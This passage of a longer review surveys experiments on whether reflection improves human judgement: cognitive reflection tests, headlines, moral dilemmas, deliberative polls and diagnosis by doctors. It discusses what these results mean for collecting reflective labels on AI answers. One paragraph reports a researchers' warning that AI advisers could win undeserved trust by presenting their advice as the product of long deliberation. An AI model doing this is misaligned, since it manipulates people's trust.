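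People also can't correct all their errors by thinking again, however long they spend. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, researchers gave people eight trick questions, told them which of their answers were wrong and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9, so people fixed only about 23% of their errors, even with feedback that reviewers rarely get. Many of the remaining mistakes probably came from weak mathematics rather than haste.

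### True and false headlines

Checking claims, as a reviewer does, is more like judging news headlines than solving a logic puzzle. In *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020), 1,012 people recruited online each saw 16 headlines that had appeared on social media and said whether each one accurately described something that had happened. Half the headlines were true and half were false, and within each group half favoured the Republicans and half the Democrats.

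About 600 participants answered each headline twice. For the first answer, they had seven seconds, the average time an earlier group took to read a headline, and had to remember five dots in a four-by-four grid. The second answer had neither constraint. The other 400 or so participants answered each headline once and took as long as they liked. A separate pre-test with 623 people used headlines with no political slant.

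The researchers tested two competing predictions. If people reason mainly to defend their own side, extra thought should make them more willing to believe welcome headlines and less willing to believe unwelcome ones, whether true or false. If they reason to find out what is true, extra thought should lower belief in false headlines, whichever party the headlines favour.

The results fitted the second prediction. After thinking, people believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. On the most natural reading of the statistical model, the odds that someone accepted a false headline fell by roughly a third, and the odds for a true headline barely changed. For example, someone who accepted 30% of false headlines in a hurry would accept about 23% on reflection. People more readily believed headlines that suited their party, but this bias was the same size in their fast and slow answers.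 Neutral headlines in the pre-test gave the same main result.

Some people answered only once, which makes it possible to check whether a hurried first answer affects the second. If it doesn't, their answers should match the other group's second answers. They did match for headlines that suited a participant's politics. For unwelcome and neutral headlines, the people who answered once distinguished true from false better. Having to commit to an answer within seven seconds seems to have made some people stick to it afterwards. Researchers who want only reflective labels should therefore not ask for a quick label first. If they need both kinds, they can get the quick ones from different reviewers.

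Extra time helped people more if they were already inclined to use it well. Those who did well on a test of trick questions were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and their advantage was larger in their second answers than in their first.

This large experiment, with its sample size and main analyses fixed in advance, is good evidence that haste makes people believe more false claims. The result may not fully carry over to professional reviewers, because a headline contains very little evidence about its own truth. Participants mostly had to judge it by its plausibility and what they already knew, whereas someone who checks a long AI answer against a source has far more evidence to find and far more that could mislead them. Bago and colleagues add that belief in false headlines was low from the start in their sample, which may have left out the people who are easiest to fool.

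### Which prompts work

In both studies, the researchers deliberately hampered people while they gave their quick answers. A better second answer might mean that reflection raises people above their normal performance, or only that they return to normal once the handicap is gone. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers must also test people who answer at their own pace without any prompt.

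Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, randomly assigned 3,667 British adults to 18 conditions, with about 200 in each. Everyone answered the same five puzzles. One was the well-known problem in which a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. (The ball costs 5 pence, not 10.) Two control groups received no reflection prompt, although one of them first wrote a few sentences about an everyday object.

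The table lists the eight conditions meant to encourage reflection. The effect size, d, is the difference from the controls divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Prompt | Correct out of 5 | Effect size d | Median time on the puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 2.24 | – | 87–93 s |
| Long training about biases | 3.17 | 0.58 | 127 s |
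| Short training about biases | 2.75 | 0.31 | 113 s |
| Written reasons for each answer | 2.55 | 0.19 | 389 s |
| £0.20 for each correct answer | 2.53 | 0.18 | 105 s |
| Recalling a time when careful reasoning paid off | 2.35 | 0.06 | 109 s |
| Instruction to rely on reason | 2.26 | 0.01 | 105 s |
| 20-second delay | 2.29 | 0.02 | 139 s |
| 10-second delay | 2.22 | −0.01 | 100 s |

Participants in the two forced-delay conditions could not submit an answer until the time ran out, and the screen told them to consider it carefully, but they scored no better than the control group. Telling people to rely on reason did not improve scores either. Isler and Yilmaz point out that much longer delays might work in other settings, such as when a person needs to calm down. On puzzles like these, a reviewer who can't submit for 20 seconds will probably just wait rather than think harder.

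Training did best. In both versions, participants tried three questions that each illustrated a common bias, learned the correct answers, and then saw a reminder on every puzzle to pause and reconsider. The long version also explained each bias and asked them to write four sentences about what they had learned. One of the practice questions was a base-rate problem, and the five test puzzles were traps of a similar kind. Isler and Yilmaz acknowledge that some of the gain may therefore be skill at spotting trick questions. If so, the result is weaker evidence about reflection in general, but a labelling project could plausibly benefit in the same way from training reviewers on the traps they will meet, such as invented quotations in fluent prose.

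Written reasons gave a small improvement, but people who wrote them took more than four times as long over the puzzles as the controls did. Writing reasons added about five minutes to the puzzles alone, while the whole session with the long training took nearly six minutes longer than that of the control group that did no writing. But a project needs to train reviewers only once, at least for as long as the effect lasts, whereas written reasons take extra time on every item. Nobody measured how long the effect lasted.

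The evidence on written reasons is also mixed. The same researchers found a larger benefit (d = 0.47) in an earlier experiment, but other researchers have found no benefit or even harm. The timing may matter. Another group in the 2022 experiment first answered each puzzle under a five-second limit, then gave a second answer with written reasons. They averaged 2.22 correct, no better than the controls. Perhaps they used the explanation to defend their first answer, though with 200 people in a group, chance could explain part of the gap.

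Beauvais (2024) asked people to justify both fast and slow answers to three kinds of problem. On two of the three, people who had answered correctly were more likely to give a sound justification if they had taken their time. Sounder justifications might be useful for training a model on reviewers' explanations as well as their verdicts, even where the extra time doesn't change the verdicts.

Isler and Yilmaz also tested the two-response design in its usual form. Participants' average scores clearly improved, from 1.65 on their first answers to 2.12 on their second, but the second answers were no better than the controls' 2.24. Nearly all the difference between quick and slow answers arose because time pressure made the quick ones worse. It caused random mistakes as well as tempting ones, even though it was fairly weak. People met the five-second limit on only about a quarter of the puzzles.

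So two-response experiments mostly measure how much accuracy people lose by rushing. Relaxing deadlines should recover some of that accuracy for reviewers who work against the clock, but should help much less for reviewers who already work at a comfortable pace.

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, had 128 people choose between two stocks using forecasts from four experts of known reliability. One group was told to decide spontaneously and as fast as possible, and the other to reflect and take its time. The second group took longer and made choices closer to the statistically best ones. The same caution applies here, because there was no neutral group and either instruction could be responsible for the difference. The researchers also compared each person's choices, decision times and confidence with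 several models of how people combine evidence. The mix of strategies was much the same in both groups, and one model fitted most people in each. Reflection seems to have made people carry out the same process more carefully, which is also how the accumulation model represents reflection.

### Asking twice and averaging

Asking a person the same question twice and averaging her answers can improve accuracy, even if she thinks no better the second time. In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions with numerical answers and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess alone. Steegen et al. (2014) repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance and found the effect again.

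Averaging a person's two guesses can reduce error because the guesses contain different random errors, which partly cancel. Suppose the true value is 100 and a person guesses 110 and then 80. Her errors are 10 and 20, but the average, 95, is off by only 5. Averaging improves on the first guess of 110 whenever the second lies between 70 and 110, so the second guess can be almost three times as far from the true value as the first if it errs in the other direction.

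For two answers with the same bias and the same variance, the expected squared error of the average is

bias² + variance × (1 + ρ) / 2

where ρ is the correlation between their random errors. Take the quick labels from the budget calculation earlier, with a bias of 5 points and a standard deviation of 20. One label has an expected squared error of 425. Averaging two labels from the same reviewer reduces this to 225 if their random errors are independent, but only to 385 if the correlation is 0.8.

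Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to make the second guess more independent of the first. They asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events. Half of them later simply gave a second estimate. The others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and then give a new one. The researchers then measured how much each kind of average improved on the first estimate:

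- Two estimates from the same student, without special instructions, reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points.
- A first estimate and one that began from the assumption of a mistake reduced it by 4.1 points.
- Estimates from two different students reduced it by 7.1 points.

The second group's new estimates were not reliably better than their first ones. Most of the benefit came from the new estimates falling more often on the opposite side of the truth from the first, in 13.6% of cases compared with 7.9% for plain repetition. The new answer was therefore useful mainly when combined with the old one, and a project that keeps only the second answer would lose most of the benefit.

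Critics reanalysed the data and disputed that the special instructions had helped. Students who just guessed again often repeated their first date, in which case averaging the two guesses changed nothing. The difference between the groups disappeared under measures of accuracy that did not depend on how often people repeated their first guess. In their reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) maintained that averaging several estimates from one person increases accuracy, and the critics agreed on this point.

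This matters for any study in which reviewers give scores or probabilities. Suppose a reviewer gives an AI answer 80 out of 100, sees that score again after ten minutes of thought, and changes it to 70. She may have found a fault. She may also have made a fresh guess of 60 and averaged it with the 80, which would tend to improve accuracy by itself. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a comparison group that gives two quick scores, and they should compare the average of those scores with the reflective ones. The problem is smaller for yes-or-no answers, which a reviewer cannot average, so it does not undermine the results on puzzles and headlines. If a second reviewer is available, her quick answer may be more useful than the first reviewer's reflective one.

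### The preference for slow thinkers

Reviewers' own reports of whether reflection helped them would be hard to trust, because people think well of slow reasoning whatever it achieves. Collecting these reports would, however, be much cheaper than running experiments with control groups.

*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports 13 studies of this preference, 11 of them with a total of 3,066 people. Participants read short descriptions of imaginary people who worked on difficult reasoning problems. Some of these imaginary people followed their intuition, with little time or effort, and others reflected deeply, with a lot of both. The description said the person's answers were very accurate, said they were very inaccurate, or didn't mention accuracy. Participants then rated how good each person was at reasoning,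 and in most studies also how smart the person was and whether they would follow the person's advice.

Participants rated the slow thinker higher in every condition. The preference was strongest when they knew nothing about accuracy, perhaps because they assumed that slower people make fewer mistakes. But it persisted when both people had answered 95% of test questions correctly, and when both were nearly always wrong. Participants in France and India showed the same preference as those in English-speaking countries.

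In one study, participants bet on which of four people would solve a new problem and won £1 if they were right. They placed 76.8% of their bets on the accurate slow thinker and 21.6% on the equally accurate fast one. The preference for the slow thinker also appeared when people had about six seconds to give a rating while remembering a visual pattern, so it does not seem to depend on an argument for slow thinking, such as that careful habits carry over better to an unfamiliar problem.

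ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, which are now old models, gave ratings very close to the human ones. If newer models share the preference, replacing human reviewers with AI would not remove it. De Neys and Raoelison also warn that advisers, human or AI, could win undeserved trust by presenting their advice as the product of long deliberation. They expect the preference to be weaker or absent for very easy questions and for matters of taste.

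Isler and Yilmaz asked people to report on their own thinking rather than judge strangers. After the five puzzles, everyone rated how much they had relied on reason and how much on gut reactions. People told to rely on reason reported far more reflection than the controls (effect size 0.93), although the two groups' scores were nearly identical. People given the short training scored better than the controls but reported no more reflection. Across all participants, reported reflection correlated with scores at only 0.40.

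A reviewer may say that a reflection prompt improved her judgement because she was told to reflect, or because she respects careful thought in general, even if her judgement did not improve. The same weakness affects endorsement, the standard by which a reflective judgement is better if the person stands by it. If she knows which of her two answers took ten minutes, she may prefer it for the time she spent, regardless of its content. Researchers could reduce this bias by showing her both answers some weeks later, unlabelled and in random order, and asking her to choose.

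## Experiments on moral, philosophical and political questions

When a reviewer changes her mind about whether it is right to kill one person to save five, researchers have no answer key to check whether her judgement has improved. They can still measure how often people change their answers, in which direction, and whether irrelevant factors, such as the order of the questions, lose their influence.

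The same change rate can go with different net shifts. Suppose 12% of people switch from "wrong" to "permissible" and 4% switch the other way. The change rate is 16% and the net shift is 8 points towards "permissible". If 8% switched each way, the change rate would still be 16%, but the net shift would be zero. Experiments that put different people in the quick and reflective conditions can only measure the net shift, which is a lower limit on the change rate.

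Researchers test for irrelevant influences by showing half the participants case A and then case B, and the other half B and then A. If the two halves judge A differently, order has affected their judgements. If reflection helps, this difference should be smaller among participants who were prompted to reflect. This is the closest thing to an accuracy test on such questions, but it is incomplete because someone who calls every act wrong would show no order effect.

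### Moral dilemmas

Most of the experiments use the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push somebody into the trolley's path. Philosophers call it utilitarian to choose the outcome with the fewest deaths, and deontological to refuse on the grounds that killing is wrong whatever it achieves.

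The psychologist Joshua Greene attributes refusals to sacrifice one person to save five to a fast emotional reaction, and utilitarian answers to a slower weighing of costs and benefits. If this dual-process theory is right, reflection should move people towards saving the five, and a model could predict much of that shift without knowing anything about the individual. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2024) describes a rival view, in which people's moral verdicts come from quick emotional responses rather than reasoning.

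In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) had some people solve three trick questions, such as the bat-and-ball problem, before judging a set of moral dilemmas. The others judged the dilemmas first. Those who started with the trick questions gave more utilitarian answers, as did people who reflected more on the trick questions.

Two attempts to replicate the effect of the puzzles failed, according to FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. One was part of a large experimental philosophy project that set its criterion for success in advance. In the other, people who saw the puzzles first were no more utilitarian than the rest. Perhaps solving puzzles doesn't make people think harder about the dilemmas that follow. The correlation between a reflective thinking style and utilitarian answers is better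 supported, but it may come from lasting differences between people, which briefly thinking harder would not produce.

In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), Bago and De Neys applied the two-response design to moral dilemmas in four experiments. More than 70% of people's utilitarian final answers had also been utilitarian the first time. Similarly, 75% of correct final answers on the base-rate puzzles had been correct from the start. The lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* quote their conclusion that deliberate corrections were "the exception rather than the rule".

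Other experiments give conflicting results about which way reflection moves people. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, the same 119 people judged a trolley dilemma by intuition, after deliberation and after a group discussion. The share of utilitarian answers fell from 52.9% to 43.7% and then to 37.0%, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. So at least 9% of participants changed their answers between the first two stages, and the true figure could be much higher. Because the researchers compared people only with themselves, some of the change could come from answering the same question repeatedly. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports an experiment in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences, which also suggests that reflection moves people away from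 utilitarian answers.

Tinghög and colleagues tested time pressure and a memory load in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) and found that neither affected moral judgements. Part of the confusion may come from the design of the dilemmas. The utilitarian answer usually means doing something and the deontological one usually means doing nothing, so a distracted person who prefers to do nothing will look deontological. According to the same lecture notes, Gawronski and colleagues (2017) separated these motives statistically and found that a memory load increased people's preference for inaction without changing their sensitivity to consequences. The notes add that this is hard to reconcile with Bago and De Neys's results, because if load makes people prefer inaction, people under load should have given fewer utilitarian first answers. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique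 of the dual-process theory, points out that some response times don't fit the theory either, since the slowest answers in some studies were refusals to act in the less emotional dilemmas.

### Choices about sharing money

The clearest measure of how often people change their answers comes from choices with real stakes. In the first of seven studies in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* (Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, 2021), 112 Hungarian students divided 100 points, worth about a dollar, with a stranger. In each round, they chose between a nearly equal split, such as 51 to 49, and one that favoured them more, such as 61 to 39. The study used the two-response design, with a four-second deadline for the first choice.

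After reflection, students changed 16.4% of their choices. They moved from the selfish split to the fair one in 8.8% of rounds and from the fair split to the selfish one in 7.6%, so the share of fair choices rose by only 1.2 percentage points. An experiment that compared only group averages would probably have found that reflection had no effect.

People who have just made a choice may repeat it to look consistent, so the measured rate of change may be too low. To check, the researchers had 82 other students choose once, at their own pace. These students took the selfish option 43.4% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the final answers in the main study. The difference was not statistically significant, but with a seven-point gap and a sample of this size, the first answer may still have had some effect. The unhurried students also took only about 2.5 seconds per choice, compared with 2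 seconds for the hurried first answers, so unlimited time doesn't guarantee longer deliberation on a choice this simple.

### Order and wording among professional philosophers

If reflection can protect moral judgements from irrelevant influences, philosophers who know the dilemmas should be among the most likely to benefit. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case, and were asked to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and how they would respond if the case were described differently. The others received no special instructions.

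Each participant rated two trolley cases on a scale from 1, extremely morally good, to 7, extremely morally bad. One was the switch case, and in the other, the person who saved the five either pushed a hiker into the trolley's path or pulled a lever that dropped someone into it. The switch case got an average rating of 3.2, on the good side of the midpoint, when people read it first, and 4.2, on the bad side, when they read it second. People who read it second had just condemned the push or the drop, and they seem to have matched their rating of the switch case to that judgement.

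Participants then chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease would kill 800 people. Programme A would save 200 for certain, and programme B had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described by deaths and 32% when they were described by lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

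Neither philosophical training nor the reflection prompt detectably reduced the effects of order or wording, even though the study was large enough to detect fairly small reductions. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these particular problems, or said they already had a stable opinion, were no less affected. Ethics professors rated the two trolley cases as equally bad 26% of the time in one order and 56% of the time in the other.

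The prompt did change people's answers. Those given it took about twice as long (98 seconds instead of 49 on the first trolley case) and were less likely to give the two cases the same rating (39% compared with 54%). They also judged the push and the drop more harshly than the control group did, again moving away from the utilitarian answer. But the prompt shifted answers by about the same amount in both orders, so the gap between the orders remained. Someone who measured only whether answers changed would have missed this and concluded that reflection had worked.

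One objection is that the wording effect may not be a mistake. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600, which would make it reasonable to choose the safe option in one version and the gamble in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same reading should produce the same pattern in the second disaster each person saw. Instead, people's second choices shifted towards what others had chosen under the opposite wording, as if the first version still influenced them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that some other rational explanation may exist.

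Even without prompting, the control group, whose members had academic training, spent most of a minute on the first case. The experiment therefore shows that an extra minute made little difference to people who already spent almost that long, but it doesn't show how they would have done with a five-second deadline.

### The reflection defence

Philosophers often test a theory against an imaginary case, but experiments suggest that people's judgements about such cases vary with culture, wording and the order of the cases. According to the reflection defence, these experiments are irrelevant because survey respondents give snap answers, and only judgements formed by careful reflection count as philosophical evidence. Kirk Ludwig and Antti Kauppinen both published versions of this defence in 2007.

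In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested the defence's assumption that reflection would bring ordinary people's answers closer to the ones most philosophers give. In one case, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to show the right time. Most philosophers say she doesn't know what time it is, while a large share of the public says she does.

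The researchers recruited people online and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of four prompts. People in the delay group had to wait 40 to 60 seconds, about twice as long as a leisurely reading takes. People in the other three groups expected double pay for a correct answer, knew in advance that they would have to explain their answer in detail, or solved a mathematical puzzle first. The repeat of the clock case used only the pay and explanation prompts.

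| Case | People | Usual answer among philosophers | Effect of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped clock | 179 | Wanda doesn't know the time | None detected |
| Stopped clock, repeated | 264 | As above | Pay moved people away from this answer |
| Pupil who gives the right date without conviction | 385 | If she knows the date, she believes it | None detected |
| Film boss who ignores a policy's artistic effects | 701 | Whether he knows them doesn't depend on their being good or bad | None detected |
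| "Gödel", a man who stole a proof | 274 | The name refers to the thief | None detected |

Kneer and colleagues made 18 comparisons between a prompt and a control group. They count two as showing some influence, both in the opposite direction to what the defence predicts. The two prompts were extra pay and a request for reasons, and only the effect of pay was statistically significant in their pairwise tests (p = 0.004, compared with p = 0.15 for the request for reasons). If the prompts had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result as strong as the one for pay would be about 7%. People who chose to take longer gave much the same answers as people who were quick, and people who described themselves as analytical thinkers gave much the same answers as those who didn't.

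These experiments could have missed small effects, but small effects would not be enough to support the defence. In the control group for the exam case, more than 80% of those asked whether the pupil knew the date said that she did, while only about 30% of those asked whether she believed it said that she did. A small effect of reflection would leave most of that gap in place. The researchers also excluded roughly a quarter of their participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. Those who remained may already have been careful readers, with less to gain from a prompt.

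A defender can answer that a minute in an online survey isn't what philosophers mean by reflection. Kauppinen has in mind a conversation in which the questioner varies the example, draws out implications and separates what a sentence means from what it suggests. Ludwig wants judgements that rest only on a person's grasp of the concepts. Kneer and colleagues call these thick conceptions of reflection, in contrast to the thin one they tested, which involves only attention, effort and time. They admit that their experiments don't bear on the thick ones.

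They raise two difficulties for anyone who falls back on a thick conception of reflection. First, philosophers themselves rarely reflect this way before they judge a case. They usually judge several cases straight away, then look for a principle that explains the pattern. Second, a definition of reflection that excludes every judgement influenced by order or wording would settle the argument by stipulation. Defenders would have to show by experiment that a long dialogue makes people less susceptible to such influences.

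That demand seems fair, but the defence still has some force for reflective labels. A developer can't infer what people would say after a probing conversation from what they say after a minute alone. Agreement with philosophers also doesn't establish that an answer is right, so lay people's failure to converge on the philosophers' answer is weaker evidence against reflection than the persistence of order effects is.

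Kneer and colleagues suggest that reflection changes answers that people would recognise as mistakes by their own standards, and otherwise gives them arguments for what they already thought. This would explain why it lowered belief in false headlines but had so little effect here. It also fits the worry that people may write reasons to defend their first answer instead of testing it. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) disputes that answers to cases like the one about the film boss are errors. Its three experiments tried to reduce any errors by showing people the good and bad versions together, giving them trick questions to solve, and explaining the effect to them.

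### Deliberative polls

Political scientists have tested something closer to the long dialogue that Kauppinen describes. James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about a policy if people had a good opportunity to consider it. The procedure has these steps:

1. Researchers survey a random sample of the public.
2. They invite participants to an event, usually over a weekend, and send them briefing materials that set out the case for and against each proposal.
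3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups with trained moderators, and agree on questions to put to a panel of experts with opposing views.
4. They answer the original survey again, in private and without having to reach a consensus.
5. A control group that did not attend answers the same questions at both times, so that researchers can allow for events in the news.

In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a poll called America in One Room. The voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Some opinions shifted greatly. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%, and support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%. Among Democrats, support for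 giving every child government bonds at birth fell from 62% to 21%. Opinions in the control group changed little. The parties' average positions moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply.

These are net shifts among the same people, so at least 39% of the Republicans must have stopped supporting the first proposal, more than twice the rate of change in the money-sharing game. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics may be more open to persuasion than those who decline, and some may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. Even so, shifts this large are hard to find in experiments that only give people more time.

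The poll can't show how much of the change in opinion came from reflection. Participants read a briefing, questioned experts, heard strangers' arguments and had several days to think, while the control group did none of this. A Republican who learned how long legal immigration takes could have changed her answer without reflecting any more than before.

Some researchers have tried to measure the effects of the procedure's parts separately. In a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, participants considered an airport expansion and a plan for towns to share tax revenue. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to discuss the airport first and half to discuss revenue sharing first, and surveyed everyone between the two discussions. At that point both halves had received the same briefing, but each had discussed only one of the topics. Discussion had a sizeable effect on opinions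 about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about before, and only a slight effect on opinions about the airport, already a familiar local controversy.

Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer reached a different result in a citizens' jury on a disputed road through a rainforest in Queensland, Australia. The jurors' views changed more while they were absorbing information than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer thought that much of the important deliberation had happened inside the jurors' heads. However, the jury had only about a dozen members, and the information phase gave them both facts and a chance to think, so the result doesn't show which of the two changed their views.

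A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to four groups, with or without a briefing and with or without enforced time to think. Existing studies only approximate this design. Philosophers given extra time but no new facts changed some of their ratings but were still just as influenced by the order and wording of the cases, while voters given time, facts and other people to talk to changed their minds in large numbers. Information and other people probably account for most of the difference, but trolley cases and immigration policy are so different that the comparison is weak evidence.

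### How predictable the changes are

How often careful thought changes a value judgement depends heavily on whether people also get information and discussion. Extra time alone changed about one in six choices in the money-sharing game and had no detectable effect on judgements in most of the philosophical cases. A weekend of briefing and discussion changed the answers of at least four in ten people on some political proposals.

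In the money-sharing game, students switched about a sixth of the time, whether they first chose the fair split or the selfish one. Without more information about the student or the round, a model could therefore do no better than predict the first choice, which would be right about 84% of the time. To improve on that, it would need some sign that a choice was likely to change, such as low confidence in the first answer on the logic puzzles.

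The political shifts look more systematic, but they are easier to predict for groups than for individuals. On whether undocumented immigrants should have to leave before they apply, a model that copied each Republican's first answer would be right for at most 61% of them, while one that predicted non-support for everyone would be right for 60%. Knowing exactly how far the group moved would therefore not help identify which members had moved. It would be enough for a developer who only needs to know how many people would support a proposal on reflection. Predicting individual reflective judgements would require data on individuals, such as their reasons or their answers to related questions, which later projects have given to language models.

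A model would also have to learn how the procedure affects people's answers. Reflection raised the number of utilitarian answers in one trolley experiment and lowered it in another, so a predictor trained on the first could be wrong about the direction of change in the second. Order and wording cause a similar problem. In the disaster cases, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble under one wording and 32% under the other. If a developer collected reflective labels from philosophers on these cases, half with each wording, without recording which wording each philosopher saw, a model would learn to predict that about 56% choose the gamble under either wording.

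## Trials with doctors and peer reviewers

Reflection needs separate testing in professionals because their quick judgements draw on years of practice. Doctors often recognise a disease from its pattern of symptoms before they have reasoned about it. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* cites experiments in which radiologists detected abnormalities in medical images with around 70% accuracy in 200 milliseconds. If training has already made quick judgements accurate, there are fewer errors for reflection to correct and more chances for it to change correct answers. But a doctor whose first impression is wrong may know enough to correct it, unlike someone who can't do the arithmetic in a trick question.

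Researchers usually test reflective judgement using written cases with an agreed diagnosis, so they can count errors. Most participants are medical students or residents (qualified doctors in specialist training).

### Telling doctors to slow down

Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave 20 internal medicine cases to 204 residents at three Canadian medical schools. In 2010, they told 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes. In 2011, they told another 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The reflective group took longer, averaging 89 seconds per case compared with 69 for the fast group, but was only slightly more accurate, diagnosing 45.0% of cases correctly compared with 44.5%.

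Because the groups came from different years, a weaker 2011 cohort could have hidden some benefit. But other results suggest that haste wasn't the main problem. Residents in both groups spent an average of 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong, and those who did better on the national licensing exam were more accurate.

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, compared the times of each of 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States with that resident's own times on other cases. Residents averaged 115 seconds on correct diagnoses and 129 on wrong ones, so the link between slow diagnoses and errors can't be due only to better doctors working faster. The extra seconds may not have caused the errors, since residents probably took longer over harder cases.

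Residents were also about 12 percentage points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones. But a resident's average confidence explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy between residents. A labelling project that sends doubtful items back for a second look should therefore pick the items where each reviewer was less confident than usual, instead of using one confidence threshold for everyone.

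### Listing the evidence for each diagnosis

The main alternative to a general instruction is a procedure called deliberate reflection, which *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes in steps like these:

1. The doctor reads the case and gives an initial diagnosis.
2. She lists the findings that support it and the findings that speak against it.
3. She lists any findings she would expect with that diagnosis but which are absent.
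4. She thinks of alternative diagnoses and makes the same lists for each.
5. She compares the candidates and gives a final diagnosis.

Suppose a patient has chest pain, breathlessness and a swollen calf, and the doctor first thinks of a heart attack. She could think about the chest pain for another minute and become more certain of her diagnosis. But if she has to list what doesn't fit, she will probably notice that a heart attack doesn't explain the swollen calf, and that a blood clot that travelled from the leg to the lungs would explain all three.

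*Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte, 2008) tested reflective reasoning with 42 medical residents in north-eastern Brazil. Each resident diagnosed 16 cases, some simple and some complex, and the researchers varied whether the residents reasoned quickly or reflectively. Reflection improved accuracy on complex, unusual cases and made no difference on simple ones. A model trained to predict reflective diagnoses could therefore mostly copy the quick diagnoses on simple cases, but it would have to recognise which cases were complex.

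In 2010, Mamede and colleagues tried to induce availability bias, in which people overestimate how likely a diagnosis is because it comes easily to mind. According to the news service HealthDay, 36 residents first evaluated diagnoses for six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which had findings similar to earlier ones but a different correct diagnosis. Going back over the findings in a structured way counteracted the bias. However, Staal and colleagues used the same method on their 117 residents and could not reliably produce the bias, which made their trial a weak test of whether reflection removes it.

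*From Classroom to Clinic* summarises another trial, in which 79 third-year residents read cases that came with a referring doctor's diagnosis, which was wrong in some cases. Reflection cut the rate at which residents confirmed a wrong diagnosis from 25.9% to 17.6%, but their final accuracy on those cases was similar to a control group's. They had often replaced the wrong diagnosis with another wrong one. When the referring doctor was right, accuracy was 62.0% with reflection and 49.1% without it.

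A reviewer choosing between two AI answers has an easier task than the residents did, because rejecting one answer means picking the other. If she has to write the correct answer herself, she faces the same difficulty they did.

Medical students seem to gain less from reflection than residents do. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, had 186 students diagnose cases by first impressions or with a short or long version of guided reflection. Neither version improved accuracy. In another experiment, described in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but students less accurate.

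Two systematic reviews have pooled trials of this kind. Prakash and colleagues (2019) covered 44 studies with 4,380 medical professionals. Only guided reflection had enough sound evidence to pool, and they estimated its effect size at 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, looked at a wider range of reasoning tools but excluded those meant only for teaching. Results varied a lot across their initial 29 studies, which had 2,732 participants. After they removed three studies in which participants had practised with the tool beforehand, the results were more consistent and the pooled effect was 0.20 (interval 0.10 to 0.29).

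At an effect size of 0.20, the average doctor with a tool would do better than about 58% of doctors without one. At 0.38, the figure would be about 65%. A labelling project that only gives its reviewers a form should probably expect an effect nearer the lower estimate, though it may get closer to the higher one if it also trains them to use the form. Staal and colleagues call the smaller effect clinically important, but they found no factor that predicted which tools would help more or which users would benefit more.

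### Bias or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why reflection helps some doctors and not others. Some think many errors happen when a mental shortcut misleads a doctor who knows enough to solve the case, and that reflection gives her a chance to use what she knows. Others think many errors come from gaps in knowledge, and that a doctor who has never learned about a disease won't diagnose it however long she thinks.

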